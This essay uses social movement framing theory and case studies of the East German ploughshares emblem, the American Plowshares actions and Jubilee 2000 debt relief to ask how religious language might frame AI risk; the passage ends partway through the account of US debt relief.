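# Biblical and theological frames in religious campaigns, and whether AI risk has an equivalent

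## How a scriptural text becomes a campaign frame

Religious campaigners have often built a public cause around a biblical phrase or idea. Peace activists on both sides of the Cold War quoted the prophecy that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares. Campaigners who wanted rich countries to cancel poor countries' debts took the name of the jubilee, the year when slaves went free and families recovered their land under the law of Leviticus. Christians worried about climate change describe human beings as stewards of God's creation, and opponents of abortion appeal to the sanctity of human life. Religious speakers are now looking for similar language about artificial intelligence. Pope Leo XIV took up the Tower of Babel in an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, and others warn of idolatry or of playing God. Whether this language can work the same way for AI depends on what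 the older phrases did for their causes, which sociologists who study protest have a vocabulary for describing.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue in which the speaker says what is wrong, who is responsible and what people should do about it. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word in 1974 for the mental schemes by which people recognise and label what happens around them. From the mid-1980s the sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford made it a standard tool for studying social movements. They treated frames as things that activists make, usually while arguing with opponents, each other and the people they hope to recruit.

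A frame is much narrower than a theology. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) distinguishes frames from ideology, a broad and lasting set of beliefs that shapes everyday life as well as politics. Activists take part of an ideology and amplify it, extend it or use it to challenge the rest. For example, Christians held beliefs about creation for centuries before anyone used them to argue about carbon dioxide emissions.

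On this account, activists make a frame by connecting separate events and experiences into one story and emphasising one element so that it stands for the whole, as civil rights marchers did with "We Shall Overcome". The elements can be old, and what is new is mostly how activists combine them. A verse of scripture suits this work well because it is short, and believers already know it and accept its authority. It can serve as a moral hook, meaning the text, image or duty that lets believers recognise an issue as one their faith already judges. A hook alone is not yet a frame. Someone who quotes Isaiah on beating swords into ploughshares still has to say whose weapons they mean and who should act.

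### Diagnosis, remedy and motive

In 1988, Snow and Benford identified three tasks of framing. The first is diagnosis, in which activists name a problem and assign blame for it. People who agree about a problem often disagree about its cause. Benford found the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s bitterly divided over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated international order, the United States, the Soviet Union or both. People can also be angry at someone other than whoever they blame. In a survey that Benford and Snow describe, Dutch farmers held the European Union responsible for their troubles but were angry at the Dutch government.

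Many diagnoses are what researchers call injustice frames, in which an authority wrongs somebody. The sociologist William Gamson argued that every frame for collective action is an injustice frame. Benford and Snow disagree, citing religious, self-help and identity movements as likely exceptions. But they find injustice frames in almost all movements that seek political or economic change, and a campaign for limits on AI would be one.

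The second job is to propose a remedy. A diagnosis tends to narrow the remedies that look reasonable, but it seldom leaves only one. American opponents of the death penalty shared a diagnosis but split into abolitionists, who wanted to end capital punishment, and litigators, who tried to save their clients one at a time.

Activists must then supply a motive, because people who accept a diagnosis and a remedy may still not act. In the disarmament movement, Benford identified four kinds of reason that activists gave one another for acting: the severity of the threat, its urgency, the likelihood that action would work, and duty. The more activists stressed how terrible and how close nuclear war was, the less they believed they could prevent it, and they overcame this by emphasizing duty. The finding matters for anyone who warns of catastrophe. It also suggests that religious campaigners may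 have a stronger sense of duty to draw on than secular ones, since an obligation to God does not depend on the chance of success.

### What makes a frame resonate

Resonance is the degree to which a frame fits what its audience already believes, values and has experienced. Snow and Benford divide it into credibility and salience, and each of these into three parts.

Credibility depends partly on whether a group's claims are consistent with each other and with its conduct. Operation Rescue, an American group that blockaded abortion clinics, professed nonviolence while using tactics that broke with the nonviolent tradition, and the researcher who studied the group concluded that this mismatch limited its wider support. Credibility also depends on evidence that supporters can point to. The Chinese students who demonstrated for democracy in 1989 cited Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet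 Union as a sign that their own government could change. Such evidence has to look real to the people the campaign hopes to reach, even if it is unsound or doesn't convince everyone. Finally, credibility depends on the speaker. Peace groups put Admiral Eugene Carroll, a former member of the defence establishment, on their platforms because an admiral who opposed nuclear weapons was harder to dismiss than a lifelong pacifist.

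Salience is how much the frame matters to the listener. One part of it is centrality, which is how central the belief is to a person's life. Benford and Snow acknowledge that nobody had directly tested its relative importance. A second part is fit with daily experience. Under communism, Czech women had done both the housework and paid jobs that the party-state chose for them. This experience led many to reject the goal of women's equality altogether, and feminist appeals drew little response in the 1990s. The third part is fit with inherited stories, which Snow and Benford call narrative fidelity. Researchers have reported it in many movements, including the sanctuary movement, in which American congregations sheltered refugees from Central America.

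Scripture helps a campaign most on that last point, and probably somewhat on centrality. It helps much less with evidence or daily experience. A congregation may know the story of Babel by heart and see no connection between it and anything that happened to them that week.

### Which causes campaigners win

While resonance concerns the match between a message and its audience, the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink looked at the issues themselves. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), they found that transnational campaigns had worked best on two kinds of issue. The first was bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short and clear causal chain links the harm to somebody responsible, and the second was the denial of legal equality of opportunity. Bob (2009), in *New human rights issues*, describes the typical successful human rights case similarly: the offender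 is a state, the offence involves death, torture or discrimination, and few steps separate the two. Police torture of a prisoner fits this description exactly, whereas a child's hunger caused by distant decisions about trade and credit fits it badly, although the injury may be just as grave.

Bob thinks this account leaves out a good deal. India's 160 million Dalits, once called Untouchables, suffer blatant discrimination, yet the main human rights organisations long neglected them. A few organisations, such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, strongly influence which grievances the world hears about, and they have their own priorities. Opponents also organise, and they appeal to principles of their own, such as property rights or the right to life. A government may also accept a moral argument but refuse to act because of the costs, which is why the political scientist Joshua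 Busby includes costs as well as values in his model of such campaigns.

Taken together, these findings suggest five questions to put to any campaign that rests on scripture.

1. Which text do the campaigners use, and does their audience already know it and accept its authority?
2. Which victim do they show? An identifiable victim is a particular person or group that an audience can picture suffering harm, as opposed to a statistic or a future possibility. (Psychologists have studied why the difference matters so much.)
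3. Which act do they condemn? A wrongful act is a definite thing that someone does and could stop doing. Without one the causal chain has no beginning.
4. Which demand do they make? A demand names a decision-maker and asks for something definite enough that one can later tell whether that person did it.
5. Which counter-reading do they face? Opponents may interpret the same passage differently, or quote another passage for the opposite conclusion.

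For AI the answers depend heavily on which danger a speaker has in mind. Present AI harms include injury to children who use chatbots, job loss and fraud. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because it acts against its makers' intentions. A preacher could name victims of present harms, but a catastrophe would affect everybody, at an unknown date, through a chain of causes that experts dispute. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in campaigning and communications, argue that messages centred on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that public concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Worry about catastrophe does not seem to displace worry about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the finding stated in their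 title, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In an announcement quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes said that the 10,800 people in the sample consistently gave priority to bias, misinformation and job loss. A religious speaker can therefore raise both kinds of danger, but a frame that works for chatbots and children may not work for catastrophe.

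### Benford's criticism and the evidence that could answer it

Benford (1997), who helped build this theory, complained in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* that researchers had spent a decade naming frames without showing that frames affect mobilisation at all. He listed several dozen, from the "killer drunk" frame to the "feuding neighbors" frame, and said that the word "frame" had become a cliché. Most studies looked at a single case, almost always one in which people had mobilised. Researchers started from the success and credited it to whatever the activists had been saying. Hardly anyone studied campaigns in which a frame failed to mobilise people. The evidence also leaned towards leaders, because researchers relied on interviews with prominent activists, press reports and the movements' own documents.

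It is circular to say that a campaign succeeded because its frame resonated if the success is the only evidence of resonance. Other factors may have caused the success. One study of the American civil rights movement, which Benford and Snow cite, attributed the victory of its "rights" frame to money, access to politicians and the repression of rival organisations, with cultural fit playing little part. This mistake is also easy to make about biblical campaigns, because people mostly remember the famous verse afterwards.

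Benford asked for systematic studies across time, movements and cultures. The comparison across countries has an obvious use here, because if activists take the same text into two societies and get different results, the text alone cannot be the explanation. The political scientist Pauline Ketelaars has come closer than most to a test on this scale. Ketelaars (2016), in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?*, compared the official platforms of 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom with the reasons that some 5,500 participants gave in their own words. That gave her a measure of resonance separate from the size of the crowd. She broke the platforms into 583 separate claims and counted how many respondents repeated each one. On average 13% mentioned a claim about daily life, against 7% for more abstract or technical claims. Blame showed a wider gap:

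| Whom or what the organisers blamed | Average share of participants who repeated it |
|---|---|
| A specific person, party or organisation | 35% |
| A general group, such as "banks" or "world leaders" | 22% |
| An abstract cause, such as "the economic system" | 13% |

This is the best support available for asking about the act and the person behind it. It also suggests that causes with a remote or technical subject may struggle. Only 18% of the claims in environmental platforms concerned daily life, compared with 61% in protests against austerity. But Ketelaars surveyed people who had already turned out, at mostly successful demonstrations, so her data still lack the failures that Benford wanted to see.

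Experiments test cause and effect more directly, because the researcher decides who reads what. In Shin and Preston's *Green as the gospel*, religious participants who read Bible passages on stewardship expressed more concern about climate change than those who read passages on human dominion over nature or a neutral text. Pacific Standard's *How to Convince Christians to Take Action on Climate Change* reports that the dominion passages did not produce a matching fall in concern. *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern* describes an experiment on more than 3,300 American adults, in which reading a fictitious article that said religious scholars agree God controls the planet's future lowered concern. These experiments suggest that some religious messages can raise concern and others can lower it, but neither shows that anyone joined a campaign as a result.

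*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk and discussion on catastrophic AI risk, a weaker design than an experiment but easier to arrange. The median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded development of advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%, and those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. The audience had chosen to attend, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more. The result shows that argument can shift such an audience, but it is little evidence of how a parish would respond.

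Past campaigns seldom allow a comparison this controlled. A historian can still look for a cause to compare before and after it adopted a scriptural text, or for a text used in two different settings. The prophecy about swords and ploughshares is unusually useful because activists in East Germany and the United States took it up in the same decade under very different governments.

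## Swords into ploughshares in East Germany and the Plowshares actions

The prophecy appears almost word for word in Isaiah 2:4 and Micah 4:3. Both prophets describe a time when the nations will come to God's mountain, God will settle their quarrels, and they will beat their swords into ploughshares and their spears into pruning hooks. No nation will lift up a sword against another, "neither shall they learn war any more". The verse suits campaigners because it describes peace as work that a blacksmith could do. But the nations disarm only after God has judged between them, so a believer may reasonably conclude that nations should keep their swords until then. Joel 3:10 reverses the image, calling the nations to war and telling them to beat their ploughshares into swords.

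### How the East German patch spread

East Germany introduced conscription in 1962, the year after the Berlin Wall cut off escape to the West. From 1964, men who refused to carry a weapon could serve in construction units (Widera 2019, *DDR-Bausoldaten zwischen Verweigerung und Protest*). These units were still part of the army, though, and the men who chose them faced discrimination in their education. The government refused to create a civilian alternative.

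East German children met the army long before they were old enough to serve. *Demo 83*, a set of notes for teachers from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education and an archive of the East German opposition, describes first-year pupils singing to soldiers about their good friends in the People's Army. Every year children practised military operations in an exercise called Snowflake. In September 1978 the government added compulsory defence lessons from the ninth year of school, which prepared boys to carry weapons and girls to serve as medics. The historian Timothy Garton Ash, who had lived in East Berlin, wrote about the peace groups in *Swords into Ploughshares* in 1983. He quotes a civics textbook that listed "implacable hatred of the enemies of the people" among the aims of education for fourteen-year-olds. He calls the defence lessons a turning point, because the Protestant churches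 criticised them publicly and from then on gave more and more room to discussions about peace.

Many young people asked their youth pastors for advice about military service. One of these pastors was Harald Bretschneider of Saxony, whose mother had pulled him from a burning house during the bombing of Dresden in 1945. He and his colleagues organised ten days of services and discussions in November 1980, which the churches called the peace decade. He timed them to end on the Protestant day of repentance because he thought disarmament required people to repent and change their own thinking, and that it was wrong to look for guilt only in others.

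In *Richtigstellung*, an open letter about the emblem's origin, Bretschneider (2018) explains why he picked this verse. The state had long harassed church youth groups, and Erich Honecker, who later led the country, had said in 1953 that their members were supposed to pray and read the Bible. A biblical verse was therefore about the safest slogan he could have chosen. For the picture he took the Soviet sculptor Yevgeny Vuchetich's statue of a muscular smith hammering a sword into a ploughshare. The Soviet Union had given a copy to the United Nations in 1959, so the statue stood in both Moscow and New York. Bretschneider reasoned that not even the East German government could object to it. Another youth pastor predicted that young people would find the image "much too Soviet".

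Printing on paper required a permit, so Bretschneider put the smith and the slogan on a fleece bookmark, because printing on fleece counted as finishing a textile and needed no permission. Pupils kept the bookmarks in their schoolbooks, and some came up with the idea of a badge, cutting out the smith and sewing him onto their parkas. For the second peace decade, in November 1981, Bretschneider and a colleague ordered 100,000 bookmarks and 100,000 patches. DDR Geschichtsmuseum Perleberg's *Fleeceaufnäher* (2024) describes a patch 7.5 centimetres square, with the smith in blue inside a red circle and a reference to Micah 4 beside the slogan. Bretschneider wrote his letter to correct newspapers that had credited a graphic artist with the emblem, so he has a stake in the story, but *Demo 83* also mentions the textile loophole.

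### Why the government struggled to condemn it

The ruling party claimed to lead the struggle for peace. It had at first used the ploughshares symbol to advertise its own policy, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources. It could hardly attack a Soviet gift to the United Nations, or attack the slogan without admitting that it wanted disarmament only in the West. Garton Ash quotes a briefing for leaders of the party's youth organisation, the Free German Youth, whose writers conceded that the symbol was good in itself and objected only to people wearing it at that moment in that country.

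Bretschneider remembers teachers and police also arguing that undiscriminating pacifism was hostile to peace and that the patch unsettled boys who had signed up to become officers. They called the patch a Western import, although it showed a Soviet statue.

The government hesitated for several months. The secret police, the Stasi, watched closely enough to send a regional party leader a report in 1981 about patches at a single school (Bundesarchiv, *Information Nr. 695/81 an den 1. Sekretär der SED-Bezirksleitung*). Police in East Berlin and some other cities made wearers remove them. On 13 February 1982, the anniversary of the bombing of Dresden, about 5,000 young people filled the city's Kreuzkirche to talk about peace, and perhaps 1,000 of them then carried candles to the ruined Church of Our Lady. The Christian Science Monitor's *E. Germany likes peaceniks*, from April 1982, connects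 this vigil with the formal ban at the end of March. Klaus Gysi, the state secretary for church affairs, told the churches that young people were misusing the emblem to show hostility to the state.

The government also campaigned for the opposite view. Colonels toured the schools, and the Free German Youth adopted the slogan "peace must be armed", a secular counterpart to Joel's verse. The youth organisation also had its own printed fleece patch, which opposed only NATO's missiles. The Deutsches Historisches Museum's *FDJ (Freie Deutsche Jugend), Gegen den Nato-Raketenbeschluss* dates the patch to 1982.

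Although the government was embarrassed, it still punished people who wore the patch. Röder (2023) reports in *40 Jahre »Schwerter zu Pflugscharen«* that police cut it off their sleeves in the street, and some head teachers cut it off too. Pupils who refused to remove it could lose their place at school or their chance of university, and apprentices could lose their contracts. Some young people stitched a plain circle where the patch had been. Garton Ash judged in 1983 that the ban had nevertheless worked.

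The churches protested the ban and then gave way. The synod, or assembly, of Saxony's regional church called the ban a "very grave error" but warned young people that it could no longer protect them. Two bishops displayed the emblem on their briefcases, even at meetings with officials. The national synod gave up the patch "for the sake of peace" in September 1982, according to the chronology in the Robert-Havemann-Gesellschaft's *Hände für den Frieden*. The churches kept the emblem for use on their own premises.

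Friedrich Schorlemmer, a pastor in Wittenberg, responded that if people could no longer show the sign, they would show how it was done. On the night of 24 September 1983, during a church congress in Luther's 500th anniversary year, a young smith named Stefan Nau forged a sword into a ploughshare in the courtyard of Luther's house. About 2,000 young people gathered around the anvil, sang, and heard readings from Micah and Isaiah. Schorlemmer and a small peace group had planned the forging in secret so that the Stasi could not stop it. Western media carried the pictures, which soon reached East Germans who had not been there.

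### What the peace groups asked for and what they got

The movement's clearest demand went beyond the verse, which contains no request to a government. In May 1981, Christoph Wonneberger, a pastor in Dresden, and two colleagues drafted a proposal for the East German parliament, the Volkskammer. Robert-Havemann-Gesellschaft's *Aufruf von 1981 zum Sozialen Friedensdienst (SoFD)* reproduces the text. They proposed that parliament create a "social peace service" with the same standing as military service. Young men would work in hospitals, children's homes and homes for the elderly, or with addicts and released prisoners. They would serve 24 months, six more than conscripts, to show their commitment and deter shirkers. The drafters were even willing to house them in barracks so that nobody could complain that they slept at home.

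This was a demand in the full sense, and officials connected it with the patch. One objection Bretschneider recalls was that the patch was the emblem of a forbidden peace service.

The drafters asked supporters to write to their regional synods, which avoided the state permit required for collecting signatures. German History in Documents and Images' *Young Christians Propose a “Social Peace Service” as an Alternative*, a translated newspaper report from 1982, describes people copying the appeal on typewriters and reading it aloud at youth meetings across the country. Some sympathisers found it too timid. A member of an East Berlin peace group, who had spent a year and a half in barracks, refused to sign because he saw little difference between stoking a stove there and caring for patients there.

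Accounts differ on how far church leaders supported the proposal. According to the newspaper report, they raised it in negotiations with the state. The Robert-Havemann-Gesellschaft writes that the official church bodies declined to adopt it because they feared damaging their relations with the government, and that pressure from church and state ended the group's work after about a year. Both accounts may be right, since church leaders could discuss the idea in private without sponsoring a bill.

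Most of the movement's other demands also concerned life inside East Germany. Garton Ash notes that many of its documents do not mention nuclear disarmament.

| Demand | What happened |
|---|---|
| A civilian alternative to military service | The government refused until February 1990 |
| Better conditions for conscientious objectors | The army took slightly more men into construction units, perhaps 1,000 in 1982, but the state still imprisoned some objectors |
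| Education for peace instead of defence lessons | Parliament wrote military training in schools into law in March 1982 |
| Fewer military toys and less glorification of the army | The government made almost no concessions |
| Withdrawal of foreign troops from both German states and a nuclear-free Europe | Police arrested Rainer Eppelmann, the pastor who organised this appeal; church leaders secured his release but advised people not to sign |

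Garton Ash concluded that the movement was "an almost total failure" as a pressure group, but he admired the peace groups for giving people somewhere to say what they thought. Most East Germans had learned as children to hold one opinion at home and another at school.

Participants and sympathisers have claimed much more since 1989. Bretschneider writes that a biblical verse made the dictatorship totter. Röder traces a line from the ploughshares movement to "No violence", the chant of the 70,000 people who marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. The civilian service that Wonneberger had asked for arrived on 20 February 1990, and a member of the Volkskammer (1990) called it a fruit of a revolution rooted in the church peace groups. The groups did give people practice in meeting and organising outside the party's control, so some connection is likely. But Röder also credits Mikhail Gorbachev's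 reforms and West German détente, and says that people grew bolder as more of their neighbours left for the West. None of these causes depended on Isaiah, and the verse may have helped keep the revolution peaceful without doing much to cause it.

### Hammers on missile parts

The American campaign began two months before the first East German peace decade. In September 1980 eight activists, including the priests Daniel Berrigan and Carl Kabat, entered a General Electric plant in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania, and hammered on two nose cones for nuclear missiles. They caused tens of thousands of dollars in damage, according to NPR's *Longtime Anti-Nuclear Activists Face Prison, Again, After Breaking Into Naval Base* (2020). A court gave them prison terms of up to ten years, but in 1990, after a decade of appeals, a judge resentenced them to time served.

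Later groups, most of them largely Catholic, took the name Plowshares and followed the same procedure. They break into a weapons site, pour out their own blood, hammer on something and wait for the guards. Waging Nonviolence's *Plowshares’ silver-haired jailbirds* (2011) explains this as a ritual meant to draw attention to nuclear weapons, which the activists regard as idols, and to atone for the sin of building them by offering their blood and freedom. This is a demanding interpretation of Isaiah, because it treats his prediction of what nations will do with their own swords as a command for the activists to carry out on the nation's behalf.

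Courts have treated Plowshares actions as crimes. Waging Nonviolence's *Disarm Now Plowshares receive sentencing* (2011) reports that five activists who entered the Kitsap-Bangor naval base in Washington State in November 2009 received terms of six to 15 months, and that about 250 supporters came to the courthouse. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun, Megan Rice, and two companions defaced a bunker that held weapons-grade uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Rice received 35 months and the two men 62 months each. An appeals court overturned their sabotage convictions in 2015, and all three went free.

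The best-known recent case is the Kings Bay Plowshares 7. On 4 April 2018, the fiftieth anniversary of Martin Luther King's assassination, seven Catholics cut their way into a submarine base in Georgia that stores much of the US arsenal of Trident nuclear missiles. The Nation's *Religious Beliefs Are Struck Down as Defense for Nuclear Protest* reports that they spray-painted messages, spilled small bottles of their blood and hammered on monuments to nuclear weapons, and that guards arrested them two hours later. Common Dreams (2019) reported that their supporters counted it as the 101st Plowshares action worldwide, which works out at fewer than three a year since 1980.

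The activists said they were following Isaiah, but the jury heard little about that. Democracy Now! (2019) reported that the court barred them from citing their religious motives and from arguing that they had broken the law to prevent the greater crime of nuclear war. *Kings Bay Plowshares activists found guilty of all charges*, by Remedios, reported that the jury convicted all seven on every count after little more than two hours. They faced more than 20 years in prison but received far less. Stephen Kelly, a Jesuit priest, was sentenced to 33 months and had already served about 30 while awaiting trial and sentencing. At Martha Hennessy's sentencing, Judge Lisa Godbey Wood said the break-in had endangered Hennessy and others at the base, according to the Jesuit magazine America (2020). Mark Colville, another of the seven, complained at his sentencing that under the court's logic nobody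 could question the legality of nuclear weapons until someone had launched them. America (2021) quoted his statement and noted that DePaul University, a Catholic institution in Chicago, had chosen the seven for a new peace award.

Outside such circles the response was weak. *Threatened with Long Prison Sentences, Anti-Nuclear Activists Decry Pentagon “Brainwashing”* (Truthout, 2019) includes an account of a tightly controlled trial from an observer sympathetic to the defendants, and describes jurors who said they had no opinion on the risks of nuclear weapons. NPR found the activists frustrated that hardly anyone was paying attention.

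Protests continue on a small scale, often without hammers. In March 2026 activists blocked the road into the Kitsap-Bangor base. Those arrested included Susan Crane, a veteran of several Plowshares actions, according to Nuclear Resister's *Activists Arrested at Naval Base Kitsap-Bangor Calling for Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The following month about 30 people gathered at a nuclear weapons parts plant in Kansas City, and police arrested nine, according to Nuclear Resister's *Nine activists arrested at Kansas City nuclear weapons parts plant* (2026). A 90-year-old man was among those who crossed the plant's property line.

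### Why the same verse drew a crowd in one country

The difficulty and risk of taking part explain some of the difference. A teenager in Dresden could join the movement by sewing on a patch, and at first nobody knew how harshly the state would respond. An American who joined a Plowshares action expected prison from the start. But difficulty and risk cannot explain all of it, because many East Germans kept wearing the patch after seeing classmates punished for it.

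Young East Germans also had a personal reason to wear the patch. They had military lessons at school, so "Neither shall they learn war any more" was close to a complaint about their own timetable. Bretschneider recalls that young people saw themselves as the soldiers who would die if war came. The United States had ended conscription in 1973, and few people ever saw its missiles, which were kept behind fences. The Plowshares activists spoke for everyone whom a nuclear war would kill, a far larger group but one that a juror in Georgia could not easily picture. Ketelaars's finding that demonstrators more often repeat claims about daily life fits this contrast. Pope Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI may face the same difficulty as the American campaign wherever people do not encounter the danger themselves.

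The two governments were also vulnerable in different ways. East German officials had praised the image they then had to forbid, so every patch they confiscated exposed a contradiction. American officials openly defended nuclear weapons as a deterrent, so activists who hammered on missile parts challenged that policy but did not expose any hypocrisy. Prosecutors could treat the hammering as damage to government property.

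Organisation mattered at least as much. The East German Protestant churches could send material to youth groups throughout the country, and people who wanted to discuss disarmament openly had almost nowhere else to go. Americans could campaign against nuclear weapons in many other ways, and hundreds of thousands marched in New York in June 1982, most in support of a nuclear weapons freeze, which they could demand without citing scripture or risking prison. The American mass movement did not form around this verse, and the Plowshares activists, who saw their actions partly as atonement, had not designed them for large numbers.

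Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, and some evidence doesn't fit the contrast neatly. The emblem also caught on in West Germany, a democracy, where Greens put it on balloons at a party conference in 1986 and added the words "in West and East". And the forging in Wittenberg enacted the verse as literally as anything the Americans did. But the 2,000 people around Nau's anvil could watch the sword change shape and sing along, whereas most Americans heard about a Plowshares action only after the arrests.

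## Jubilee and the cancellation of poor countries' debts

The jubilee campaigners achieved much more than the thousands of young East Germans who wore the ploughshares emblem, whose government gave them almost nothing they asked for. Jubilee 2000 asked the world's richest governments to cancel the debts of the poorest countries by the end of the millennium. In 1999 those governments more than doubled the relief on offer, and in 2005 they promised to write off most of what remained. The campaign clearly won some of this relief, but it is harder to tell how much its appeal to the jubilee in Leviticus helped.

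### What Leviticus and Deuteronomy prescribe

Under Leviticus 25, the Israelites were to count forty-nine years and then sound a ram's horn to announce the fiftieth as a jubilee, a year of liberty. Families who had sold their land got it back, and Israelites who had sold themselves into service because they were poor went home. A sale of farmland therefore worked like a lease, in which the buyer paid for the harvests left before the next jubilee. Nobody could sell land permanently, because it belonged to God and the Israelites were his guests.

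The chapter forbids charging interest to the poor but has no rule for cancelling loans. That rule comes from Deuteronomy 15, which required creditors to release their fellow Israelites from debt every seventh year. *Bankers and prophets* (Marshall, 2010) describes the misfortune behind both laws. After a drought or an illness, a family borrowed to survive, lost its land when it could not repay, and ended up in something close to slavery. Campaigners and journalists usually treated the two laws as one. For example, *Jubilee 2000*, a Christianity Today news story from 2000, describes the jubilee as an instruction to forgive debts and free slaves every 50 years.

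Opponents of debt relief could have cited Deuteronomy 15:3, which allows Israelites to keep collecting from foreigners, since the debts at issue in the 1990s were all owed by foreigners. Verse 9 warns lenders against refusing a poor neighbour because the year of release is near. Whoever wrote it had already noticed that people stop lending when they expect to lose their money, which became the main economic argument against debt relief. But the opponents who mattered were finance officials and legislators, who argued about incentives and corruption rather than Deuteronomy.

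### How the text became a demand

In the early 1990s Martin Dent, who taught at Keele University in England, thought of a jubilee for the year 2000. He began with his students and soon attracted British charities such as Christian Aid, and the campaign formally started in April 1996. Others also have a claim to the idea. Marshall names Isabel Carter, an evangelical Christian, as the probable originator and gives Pope John Paul II a leading part. David Beckmann, a Lutheran pastor who led the American anti-hunger group Bread for the World, wrote in Commonweal in December 2000 that it all began when the African Council of Churches called for debt forgiveness.

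American activists had by then been working on debt for about ten years. Development groups and churches ran a Debt Crisis Network from 1985 to 1990 and a Debt Action Coalition from 1991 to 1993. *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry* (Busby 2007) reports that both dissolved partly because activists could not find a suitable "handle" for influencing policymakers. The activists already had moral arguments. *Making the Case for Jubilee* (Donnelly 2007) examines statements by a Vatican commission in 1987 and the American Catholic bishops in 1989, which helped establish the claim that excessive debt payments were unjust. Jamie Drummond, formerly Jubilee 2000's global strategist, called the new campaign a "rebranding" of the old ones.

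The rebranding included a deadline and a much more definite request. In November 1998 campaigners from many countries met in Rome and settled on a minimum demand with four parts:

1. Creditors would make a "one-off" cancellation.
2. It would cover the "unpayable" debts of the poorest countries.
3. They would finish before 2001 began.
4. The process would be fair and open to scrutiny.

Anyone could check at the end of 2000 whether governments had done this. The term "one-off" limited what a finance minister was agreeing to, although it also departed from the Bible, where the release recurs every seven or fifty years. "Unpayable" confined the request to money that creditors were unlikely to recover, but it also left room for dispute. Creditors judged a debt mainly by comparing it with a country's exports, whereas the campaign counted as unpayable any debt that kept people from meeting their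 basic needs.

The campaign also had a wrongful act to condemn. Most people think it bad to refuse a beggar and worse to take money from her, even if she ends up equally poor. Roodman (2010), in *The Arc of the Jubilee*, considers this quirk of moral intuition the main source of the campaign's leverage. A government that collected debts from Mozambique was taking money, so campaigners could accuse it of injustice, while aid groups could only ask it to be generous. Campaigners could also point to victims such as Joao, a Mozambican boy who, Beckmann wrote, would have had to sell 4,400 baskets of oranges to repay his share of a debt his country had run up before he was born.

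The case for debt relief could be made without scripture. In 1986 Oxfam told the British public that for every £1 they had given for famine relief in Africa, the West had taken back £2 in debt payments. Roodman credits that early pressure with turning the British government into the strongest advocate of debt relief among the major creditors. The jubilee added a deadline and an authority that conservative Christians in particular accepted. At the 1998 summit in Birmingham, some 50,000 people formed a human chain around the leaders of the G8 (the seven largest rich democracies, or G7, and Russia). Most of the protesters came from churches and church-linked charities.

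### Busby's model of costs, values and gatekeepers

Busby asks why governments sometimes act on moral grounds against their own material interests, and why the same campaign succeeds in one country and fails in another. He lists six conditions that help a frame succeed: a calm international situation, an event that focuses attention, credible information, low costs, a match with the country's values, and support from gatekeepers. He argues that the first three were present for both successful and unsuccessful campaigns in the 1990s, so he bases his explanation on costs, values and gatekeepers.

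Costs and values give four possible situations:

| | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Frame fits the country's values** | Cheap moral action: the government agrees | Costly moral action: the outcome depends on gatekeepers |
| **Frame does not fit** | Indifference: the outcome depends on gatekeepers | Hostility: the government refuses unless others coerce it or campaigners find a better frame |

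A gatekeeper is an official with the power to block or delay a policy. In Britain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer could approve and pay for debt relief almost alone. In the United States, the president and the treasury secretary needed the support of several congressional committee chairs. Campaigners need more arguments when there are many gatekeepers, because a reason that persuades one may not persuade another, and they will probably also need political pressure. Gatekeepers matter most in cases of costly moral action, where a government can accept a real sacrifice if its gatekeepers care enough about the values at stake.

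Busby applied the model to the G7 countries. He measured the fit with values by the share of people in each country who told the World Values Survey that they were religious, averaged over four rounds between 1981 and 2001. He measured cost by each country's share of the debts that 40 poor countries owed to G7 governments. The table also shows when each government agreed to cancel all such debts owed directly to it.

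| Country | Religious | Share of G7 claims | Busby's category | Accepted full cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 73% | 1.6% | Cheap moral action | March 2000 |
| United Kingdom | 51.5% | 6.8% | Cheap moral action | December 1999 |
| Italy | 85% | 9.5% | Cheap moral action | February 2000 |
| United States | 82.5% | 13.8% | Cheap moral action | September 1999 |
| Germany | 64% (west), 31% (east) | 14.6% | Costly moral action | April 2000 |
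| Japan | 26% | 24.8% | Hostility | April 2000 |
| France | 49.97% | 28.9% | Hostility | April 2000 |

Some countries fall close to the thresholds Busby used to categorize them. His threshold for religiosity was 50%, and France was 0.03 percentage points below it and Britain 1.5 points above. His threshold for cost was the average share, 14.3%, with the United States just below it and Germany just above. He says the general pattern matters more than the exact thresholds.

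But cost alone predicts much the same pattern. The four governments that held the least debt were the first four to accept full cancellation. Religiosity predicts the timing less well, since Germany acted with the last group even though West Germans were more religious than the British. Busby acknowledges that material interest partly explains what governments did, but argues that it cannot explain who paid promptly. Japan, with large claims, began paying into the international fund for debt relief sooner than the United States, which had much less at stake and took two years to make its first contribution. Material interest also doesn't explain why creditors reopened the subject in 1999, only three years after agreeing on their first joint scheme, the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) initiative. Busby examined two governments more closely to see whether religious arguments changed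 anyone's mind.

### Persuading the United States

At the G8 summit in Cologne in June 1999, creditors promised about $27 billion in new debt reduction. Congress had to approve the American contribution of $920 million. Approval looked unlikely because Republicans controlled both houses, many of them had promised to cut foreign aid, and a scandal had weakened President Clinton. Other creditors held back while the American money was in doubt.

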